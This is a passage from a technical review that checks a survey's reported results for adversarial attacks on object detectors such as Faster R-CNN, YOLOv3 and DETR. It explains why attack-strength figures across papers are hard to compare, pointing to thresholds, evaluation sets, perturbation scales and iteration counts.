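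Nguyen and colleagues define mAP as an average over IoU thresholds, but these scores appear to use a single threshold of 0.5, as a later table in the survey does. For three of the ten-query results, the percentage drop they report doesn't match the remaining mAP. For example, they report a drop of 14.77% for TOG's fabrication attack on Faster R-CNN, but mAP fell from 58.1% to 45.0%, which is a drop of 22.5%.

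Untargeted TOG did the most damage with ten queries and took less than four seconds per image. With one query, the vanishing version was stronger than the untargeted one on both detectors, so the ranking of attack goals depends on the number of iterations. DPatch was nearly harmless, but it was designed for far longer runs, and the original implementation used up to 200,000 iterations.

In three of the four comparisons, EBAD did slightly less damage with ten queries than with one, and in the fourth it did the same. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the perturbation shrinking during the run, from the limit of 10 levels to around 5. Their PSNR figures don't fit this explanation. For the single version on Faster R-CNN, PSNR fell from 32.05 to 31.83 decibels, which means the perturbation grew slightly.

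The survey's test of TOG on YOLOv3 nearly replicates Chow and colleagues' experiment, with the same architecture and backbone, the COCO dataset and ten iterations. The detectors started from similar scores, 54.16% in the original and 52.8% in the survey. Chow and colleagues' attack reduced the score to 3.52% with a budget of about 8 levels, while the survey's attack reduced it only to 21.7%, about six times as high, with a budget of 10.

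Weaker noise probably doesn't explain the gap between the survey's results and the original ones. If PSNR has its usual definition, the survey's perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 6.3 levels, compared with 5.1 in the original. Nguyen and colleagues had to rewrite TOG for a different software framework, and they warn that their results may differ from the published ones. They also don't give the step size, and a different step size could account for part of the gap. Their figures therefore compare these implementations fairly, but don't establish how strong each method can be.

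### Why published figures are hard to compare

Nguyen and colleagues leave the fooling ratio out of their experiments because every paper defines success differently. Even when two papers use the same formula, several settings can change the result.

The confidence threshold affects every measure that counts boxes. Suppose an attack lowers the four cars' confidences by 0.25 each, to 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector still finds all four cars. At 0.5, it misses two of them. At 0.7, which Chow and colleagues give as Faster R-CNN's default, it found three cars before the attack and finds none afterwards, so the vanishing rate is 100%. AP is 1.0 in all three cases if the evaluator keeps the low-confidence boxes. Kang and Baek use a threshold of 0.25 to count detections and 0.001 to compute mAP, so the two terms of QCI come from different sets of boxes.

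Papers also differ in what they treat as the correct answer. Chow and colleagues compute mAP against the ground truth but success rates against the detector's original predictions. If a detector found three of four cars and an attack removes two of them, the vanishing rate is 67%, while the false-negative rate rises from 25% to 75%. The original predictions also include false boxes, and removing one counts as a success in the vanishing rate even though it improves the output.

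Many experiments use only part of a dataset. Kang and Baek found that their 1,000 images gave stable estimates when compared with all 5,000, but smaller samples can be less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues report that EBAD lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 17.4% in an experiment on 500 random images and by 22.4% on the full set. For YOLOv3, the drops were 22.8% and 22.0%, respectively. Other settings may have changed between the experiments, but the five-point difference for Faster R-CNN is larger than many of the gaps between competing attacks.

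Even when a paper reports ε, its scale can be unclear. Kang and Baek write their L∞ budgets as fractions of 255 but their L2 budgets as 10, 20 and 30. On a 640 × 640 colour image, an L2 change of 30 is a root-mean-square change of 6.9 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 0.03 levels if they run from 0 to 255. Only the 0 to 1 scale is plausible, because their attack removed 96% of the mAP with this budget.

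The iteration count should be high enough that more steps no longer change the result. EMS-YOLO, for example, appeared to fail differently at 100 steps than at 10. The survey's limit of ten queries is reasonable for testing attacks that use little compute, but it can't show how robust a detector is.

Weak attacks and masked gradients can both make a detector look robust. One useful control is to compare the attack with random noise of the same size, much like the shuffled perturbations in the DAG experiments. Another is to compare the white-box attack with perturbations computed on other models, which should do less damage.

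The DETR results reported by Nguyen and colleagues fail the second test. The researchers describe DETR as relatively robust because EBAD, with full access to the model, lowered its mAP by only 8.0%. Perturbations computed on RetinaNet lowered it by 8.8%, and random noise within the same perturbation budget lowered it by 5.5% in a separate experiment on the full dataset. EBAD therefore hardly used its access to DETR. Masked gradients can't be the reason, because AFOG used DETR's gradients to remove about 90% of its mAP with a smaller budget.
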